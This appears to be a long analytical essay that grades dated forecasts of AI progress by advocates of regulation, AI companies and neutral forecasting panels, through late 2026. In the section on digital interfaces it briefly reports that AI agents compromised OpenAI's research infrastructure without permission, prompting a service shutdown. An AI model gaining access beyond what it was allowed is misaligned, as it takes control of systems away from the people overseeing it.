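In November 2014 a comment by Elon Musk appeared on Edge.org, a website for debate among scientists and writers, and disappeared soon afterwards. Musk wrote that AI, excluding narrow systems built for one task, was advancing incredibly fast, and that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was "in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most. A representative told the news site Mashable that Musk had emailed the comment to Edge's editor and hadn't meant it for publication. Musk made no policy request in the comment, but had told an audience at MIT a month earlier that AI might need national or international regulation.

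The ten-year period in Musk's warning ended in November 2024 without a catastrophe caused by general AI, so on an ordinary reading the warning was too early. Strictly, though, he warned only of a risk by then, and nobody can show that the risk was absent.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had previously thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. That month he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". He asked only that people worry now, because nobody really knows.

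Later the same month, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, to oversee the most powerful projects.

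Yoshua Bengio testified at the same Senate hearing as Amodei in July 2023. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said leading researchers used to think human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away and now believed "it could be within a few years or decades". He worried about a timeline of "say five years", because governments would need longer than that to prepare. He urged governments to limit who has access to powerful systems, make sure those systems act as intended, and pay attention to how intelligent they are and how much they can affect.

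In October 2024 Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". It gave legislators a deadline but didn't predict what AI would be able to do by then, or say how anyone would know that the window had closed, so it can't be scored as a capability forecast. By the end of April 2026, when the eighteen months ran out, California and New York had passed laws on the largest AI developers and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply, but the US Congress had passed no comparable law.

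### How a wide range protects a forecast

Hinton's range covers 15 years. If he was sure of the range and thought every year in it equally likely, he gave each year a chance of about 6.7%. Bengio's "a few years or decades" could mean anything from 3 to 40 years, which on the same assumptions gives each year only 2.7%. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, a grader who checks only whether the date fell inside the range will count both forecasts as correct, although Hinton gave that year about two and a half times as much probability.

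OpenAI's forecast is even harder to prove wrong because it only calls the outcome "conceivable", and an event with a 1% chance is conceivable. The forecast also has two conditions, and a machine could exceed experts in most fields for years before companies used it to do a large corporation's work.

A wide range can still be honest. Hinton said he had little confidence, and a narrow range would have hidden that. Bengio's case for acting in 2023 also depended mostly on the early end of his range, because a fair chance of human-level AI within five years would justify starting work on a law even if 30 years was more likely. But he didn't tell the senators how likely he thought human-level AI was within five years, which they needed to know.

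A wide range can also start too late. Hinton's begins in May 2028, so his forecast will be wrong if machines overtake human intelligence in 2027.

### Anthropic's March 2025 submission

The clearest test so far is a forecast in the recommendations for a national AI plan that Anthropic (2025) sent the White House on 6 March 2025. Anthropic gave three versions of the forecast, two in the submission and one in a summary on its website.

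- Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (the submission). This names the earliest plausible date, so a late arrival wouldn't prove it wrong.
- "We expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" (Anthropic's summary). This can fail in the spring of 2027.
- Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" (the submission). This can fail on 20 January 2029, when the president's term ends.

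The summary attributes its version to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Outsiders mostly repeated the summary. For example, Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quoted it as the submission's own wording. It is fair to hold Anthropic to a sentence it published, though an official who read only the submission would have seen a softer claim about 2026 and a firmer one about 2029.

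Anthropic's requests were also mixed. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and to build up its own ability to check them for national security risks. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports and help protecting AI companies from theft. It also recommended 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 and much wider use of AI in federal agencies, both of which would probably have helped its business. It made its request for binding rules on developers conditional, saying companies should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

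OpenAI answered the same White House request very differently. According to Transformer, the company opposed mandatory testing and wanted protection from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's policy request changed far more between 2023 and 2025 than its forecast did, and the company was no less optimistic about the technology. Two months before its response, Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

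Transformer concluded that OpenAI's answer disproved the theory that AI companies talk about risk to win rules that keep out competitors. The answer is good evidence that the theory was wrong about OpenAI in 2025, but it is little evidence about Anthropic, which was still asking for some rules.

### Turning "powerful AI" into a test

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who doubted the forecast, proposed a way to score it in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He inferred that powerful AI should be able, with almost no human help, to do AI research, most remote scientific work, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as false.

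Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic hadn't stated a probability, so he assumed that "we expect" meant about 50%. On those figures, if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, Anthropic's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25 and Greenblatt's is 0.004. If it does arrive, Anthropic still scores 0.25, but Greenblatt scores 0.88.

Greenblatt put the chance of a miss at 94%, and Anthropic put it at 50%. A miss would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely under Greenblatt's view, which is weak evidence that Anthropic forecasts badly. A hit would be fairly strong evidence that Anthropic understood something Greenblatt had overlooked, because it would be more than eight times as likely under Anthropic's view.

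### The four properties in December 2026

The four properties of powerful AI that Anthropic listed in its submission are easier to satisfy than the description in Amodei's essay, which also required millions of copies that work at 10 to 100 times human speed and use computers more skillfully than the most capable people.

The first property is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. AI has met this standard in mathematics. Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. He guided the approach until near the end, when Claude moved well ahead of him. A computer has checked every step. Mathematics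 has no Nobel Prize, but generations of the world's best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis. A model with this ability can probably also match the leading researchers in theoretical computer science, because the two fields are similar.

The evidence from other sciences is much weaker. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in effect a judgement that the model couldn't replace world-leading specialists in that field. Mathematics also has an advantage over most sciences, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. Researchers in most disciplines have to decide which experiments are worth running, and AI still seems to be some way behind the best people at that. Even *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts very fast progress,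 models AI's research judgement as typically matching that of a median researcher in September 2026.

The second property is the ability to use every digital interface that a person has at work, including text, sound, video, a mouse and a keyboard. In October 2024, before it made the forecast, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could move a cursor and type. That version completed 15% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use on which people complete about 72%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 66% on a revised version in November 2025, so the models of late 2026 have very probably passed the human score. Agents have also entered systems without permission. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving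 AI*.

But Anthropic wrote "all interfaces", and in tests of visual judgement from late 2026, models misread scenes that most people understand. An agent that misreads pictures or videos can't use everything on a screen as well as a person can. AI therefore has this property in part, and probably in full for most text-based work.

The third property is the ability to work through complex tasks over hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed, as a highly capable employee would. The best figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates how often agents finished OpenAI researchers' tasks without human intervention.

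| Tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the rise may partly reflect changes in the work researchers gave agents.

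OpenAI's measure is stricter than Anthropic's property in one respect, because an agent that needs any human intervention fails the measure, while a good employee may ask questions. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier OpenAI analysis had needed at least one intervention. Some interventions presumably answered reasonable questions, while others may have corrected an agent that was going wrong. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI has partly met Anthropic's property. It can sometimes work for days, but a highly capable employee wouldn't need help with most assignments that take an afternoon.

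The last property is the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Its weakest version was also met before the forecast. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots, and it planned and ran chemical reactions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. These laboratories were built for remote control, so they are much easier to run than an ordinary factory or workshop. Anthropic didn't say how well a system had to control the equipment, or how much of it, so "partly met" seems the fairest verdict.

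| Property | Verdict on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobel-level ability in mathematics | Met |
| Nobel-level ability in most other disciplines | Unmet, on the public evidence |
| Use of all digital interfaces | Partly met |
| Long independent tasks | Partly met |
| Control of physical equipment | Partly met |

No publicly known AI system had met Anthropic's definition of powerful AI by early December. The companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so outsiders could learn late that one had met it. The forecast has about four months left if "early 2027" ends in March.

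### Is the forecast on schedule?

Greenblatt also worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what would have to happen during 2026 if the forecast was right and progress was fairly smooth. By June, agents would succeed at most engineering tasks that take an AI company's employees two weeks. By September, they would succeed at most tasks that take many months, and engineers would work about five times as fast. By December, AI would do all or nearly all of the research engineering.

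OpenAI's figures are far behind that schedule. In October its agents completed only about a third of the tasks that take most of a working day. OpenAI is a different company from Anthropic, and its researchers may be assigning harder work as agents improve, but neither point is likely to explain a gap between hours and months. The figures are even a little below what Greenblatt expected, which was that by early 2027 agents would complete a full day's engineering task more often than not.

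Another measure suggests much faster progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

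Speeding up overall progress is harder than speeding up engineering, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power or for an experiment to finish. A 1.7-fold gain in overall progress therefore implies that AI is helping with much more than writing code.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

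Anthropic has made a similar claim in a document with legal consequences, telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

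If the acceleration continues, agents could improve quickly enough to make the forecast nearly right, even though the 2026 milestones were not met. But most of the four properties would have to go from partly met to met within a few months, so the forecast is more likely to be wrong than right by early 2027. An error of one year would matter much less to a legislator than an error of ten.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

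The best-known public forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* describes month by month how an imaginary company automates its programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said that they were highly uncertain.

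Kokotajlo's median date had already moved to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* was published. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that they kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team expected the events later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was only about a 20% chance of events moving faster.

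The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. This forecaster could truthfully put 2027 in a title while thinking there was a 70% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by the end of that year.

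In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they compared the earlier forecast's most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The group then published a history of the medians that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had held.

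| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In 2021 Lifland estimated a late date partly because he assumed that people worried about AI were biased towards early ones. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

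Both men moved their dates later during 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July the pair raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they published their verdict on each prediction. The average combined very different results. They estimated that the boost AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point, as a critic noted in an exchange on Second Thoughts. Predictions about data centres and test scores had done much better.

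The forecast dates then became earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After METR's investigation, Lifland and colleagues wrote on 10 November that AI good enough to replace an entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They said a research speed-up as large as METR's put the world five months ahead of the scenario, and they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

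The new evidence showed that their own model was wrong. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. That suggests the model was overconfident and predicted progress that was too slow.

Kokotajlo's expected date for AGI moved about three years later and then most of the way back within two years. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and these forecasters have documented their changes unusually well. But a legislator who had treated any one of these medians as a firm date would have had to revise the timetable more than once. The forecasters' basic warning, that AGI might come soon, hardly changed.

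### Forecasts about jobs and the economy

The same people's economic forecasts are harder to judge. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic expected that 2025 would "likely mark the beginning" of more visible, large-scale economic effects. That was right if spending on AI counts as such an effect. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. But this was mostly the effect of building AI, and the submission was about the effects of using it.

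Researchers found less of an effect on work. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that it had found no discernible disruption to the US labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. But Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The effects may therefore have begun in 2025, but they weren't large-scale.

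Amodei made a more alarming forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios, a news site, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt concluded in November that this hadn't happened, though he thought AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its projects. But the staff reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster. AI can write most of the code without having the expected economic effect, since people may still spend their time deciding what to build and checking that it works.

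Revenue has been easier to predict than jobs. Lifland and colleagues found that AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the level predicted in *AI 2027*, and according to a later account on Second Thoughts, it had passed the prediction. Companies will pay for a useful tool well before it can replace the person using it, so revenue can grow quickly while employment barely changes.

### Have advocates cried wolf?

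Critics often say that people who warn about AI keep predicting disasters that don't happen. The journalist Kevin Roose said at a *New York Times* event in December 2024 that people had begun to discount the warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

The usual reply to critics is that they rarely quote a prediction whose date has passed. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for a catastrophe, and neither did that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed. OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it worried about fake news and other misuse, not because it thought the model might end the world.

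A list of dated claims mostly supports the reply.

| Claim | End of period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014: serious danger within ten years at most | November 2024 | Too early, on an ordinary reading |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Too early |
| Musk, 2024: AI probably smarter than any single human by the next year | December 2025 | Too early |
| Anthropic, 2025: large-scale economic effects start to show | December 2025 | Right for investment, doubtful for jobs |
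| Anthropic, 2025: powerful AI expected | Early 2027 | Still open |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | December 2027 | Still open |
| Anthropic, 2025: powerful AI during this administration | January 2029 | Still open |
| OpenAI, 2023: expert-level AI "conceivable" | May 2033 | Unscorable |
| Hinton, 2023: 5 to 20 years | May 2043 | Still open |
| Bengio, 2023: "a few years or decades" | None | Unscorable |

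Musk and Amodei have each missed dates, so the charge of raising false alarms has some force against them. But of the four claims whose dates have passed, only Anthropic's claim about the economy appeared in a document that contained a request to a government. The others appeared in a private email, a social media post and remarks at a public event. None of Hinton's or Bengio's forecasts about general AI has come due yet, so none can be called a false alarm.

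If the reply is right that too few of the advocates' claims have passed their deadlines to show a habit of false alarms, then there are also too few to show that advocates forecast well.

Proposals, as well as predictions, have damaged their credibility. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict controls on models trained with at least 10^23 operations. Developers would have had to pause or withdraw any model that they couldn't show to be "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and it caused no catastrophe. Someone can sensibly want precautions against a disaster they consider unlikely, so the proposal wasn't a forecast. But a legislator who remembers that the threshold turned out to be far too low may not care about that distinction.

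The deadlines for more of these claims will pass soon, and the people who made them will have to say whether they were wrong. Greenblatt worries in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that Anthropic won't admit a miss on powerful AI, or will admit it late, because it has an incentive to say that its predictions were basically right. The definition of powerful AI would make that easy, since a company could point to the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that its forecast had come true on time. Anthropic could prevent this dispute by saying now which of the four properties in the definition it thinks its models have, and what they would have to fail at in July 2027 for the forecast to count as wrong.

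## Do forecasters with no policy to argue for do better?

An advocate who gets a date wrong may have shaded it to help a cause, or may simply have found AI hard to forecast. To tell which, we need forecasts of the same things from people who weren't asking for a law. Advocacy is a plausible cause if those people made smaller errors or erred in the opposite direction, but it explains little if they made the same errors.

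### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts as well as persuasive arguments. Participants therefore had a reason to report what they believed, which a witness before a committee may not have.

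By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
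| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On each question, the experts assigned the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

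Language models improved faster than expected, and this affected all four results, so they aren't independent tests. Anyone who believed in fast progress, for good reasons or bad, would have done well on all four. Forecasts about a technology that progressed more slowly give a useful check.

### Do experts expect too much of their own field?

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the same tournament's questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

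Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. If their advantage on AI came simply from knowing more, they should have been more accurate in both fields. A plausible reason for their optimism is that people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to spend a career on it. But the evidence is six results from two fields, and the climate experts may have relied too heavily on official targets and announced projects.

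The advocates Hinton, Bengio and Russell are all AI researchers. If AI researchers in general expect faster progress than superforecasters do, a gap between Bengio's forecasts and the superforecasters' is only weak evidence about the effect of advocacy. It is fairer to compare the advocates with AI researchers who haven't asked for a law.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

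Individual participants also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat continuing the trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a forecaster's record in other subjects seems to be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

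It is even weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the tournament's most and least accurate forecasters were equally worried about human extinction.

An earlier contest had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI tests. Sarma and colleagues report that professional superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had corrected much of their error, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

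### A survey of worried people

Worry about AI might bias forecasts even when the forecasters aren't arguing for regulation. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and they were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

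| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
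| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

If worry had led these respondents to overestimate AI, their forecasts should have been too high. Only the software forecast was clearly too high, and two of the others were too low by at least 12 percentage points. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced a jump from 2% to 24% on the benchmark around the time the survey opened, and some respondents saw the new figure before answering.

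Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and related risks from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI takes this to mean that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution, so the respondents may have misjudged the company's caution more than the models' abilities. Some had assumed that OpenAI would avoid reporting a higher risk.

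Their largest proportional errors were about how people would respond to AI. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. Some respondents had predicted that concern would surge as AI took jobs. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same weakness in Kokotajlo's well-known 2021 predictions. Most of the technical forecasts held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

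Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with later dates did very slightly better, though chance could explain the difference. One year of forecasts therefore can't show whose long-range dates to trust. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will replace workers, because they disagree about what the tests measure.

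### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It asks the same people for forecasts every month, so researchers can eventually score the forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

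Policy organisations employ many of the people who write to governments about AI. If policy work distorted forecasts, their staff's forecasts might differ from those of the rest of the panel. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between policy professionals, computer scientists, economists and people in industry, few of them statistically significant. The groups were large enough for a big gap to show. In the second round, 97 of the 277 experts worked at policy think tanks and 63 were computer scientists.

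This is useful evidence against a general bias among policy professionals, but it leaves two possibilities open. Some think tanks want strict rules and others want almost none, so opposite biases could cancel out in the average. A person might also give an honest number in a survey but a more alarming one when arguing for a policy to a legislator.

Murphy and colleagues contrast the median expert with the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In the spring of 2026, panelists were asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The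 median date, assuming that happened, was 2050. Half of 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel's overall median is later than that.

### A vote share reported as a probability

One of LEAP's most quoted results was wrong as first published. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. But the researchers had asked the experts what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not the probability of the scenario.

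Suppose a panelist is nearly certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. That panelist should answer the question with about 25%, despite thinking rapid progress very unlikely. Another panelist could give the same answer while thinking rapid progress quite likely. After readers objected in November 2025, the institute reworded the result as a predicted share of the panel.

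Readers also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as AI that could handle about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. One of the researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The correction weakens only one of the comparisons between the panel and company leaders. The panel's forecasts for specific tests were also much lower than the leaders' claims implied, and several can already be scored.

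### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025 LEAP asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. One had been solved in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

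AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time, and includes a computer-checkable version. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day.

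The experts' forecasts look far too cautious, but the question's rules for what counts as solved make them hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The superforecaster Dan Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2%, because a proof would have had to be published by the end of 2025. His forecasts for 2030 and 2040 were 40% and 80%.

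In late November the Riemann proof was still waiting for Clay's recognition, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The only earlier award came more than seven years after the proof was published. If Clay takes as long again, the answer for 2030 will be "no", and an expert who said 20% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.04 despite having badly underestimated AI.

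The rules for what counted as a solution can't explain all of the experts' caution. To count by the end of 2030, a proof would have to appear in print by the end of 2028, more than three years after the survey. The experts gave only a one in five chance of all of this happening in time. Many of the pessimists also doubted the technology itself, writing that these problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs and that models could only recombine known techniques. If "solve" is given its ordinary meaning, their forecasts were too late.

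Optimists on the panel often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Pessimists mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland said much of the forecast depended on "whether the CEO of Google DeepMind is a serious person or not". About 20 months after the remark, a rival company solved the problem that reporters had linked to it. A forecaster who gave the remark no weight because of Hassabis's financial interest would have missed some of the best evidence available.

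Other groups did no better. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). On the Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, though the question required AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof.

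Even OpenAI was surprised when, by its account, its model solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The company had set the model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and "we didn't expect it to solve any", the researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had asked the US Senate to regulate AI in 2023, so in this case an advocate of regulation underestimated AI progress.

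### Tests, time horizons and ordinary work

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on tests. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast was a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the public expected 50%. By September 2026, Todd writes, the best score was 94%. In late 2025 the experts forecast a score of 14% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, though the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

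METR's time horizon is a less abstract measure. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level, such as 80%. In April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked how high the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. Experts' median answer was 3.4 hours and superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Todd had forecast six hours and still considered that on track in October, so the panel's medians were almost certainly too low.

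Specialists who worry about AI also underestimated its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by December. Within two months, METR's estimate had risen from five hours to about 12, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

These estimates are rough. METR's range for that 12-hour figure was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth that LEAP asked about is above 30 minutes,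 so this problem doesn't explain the panel's errors.

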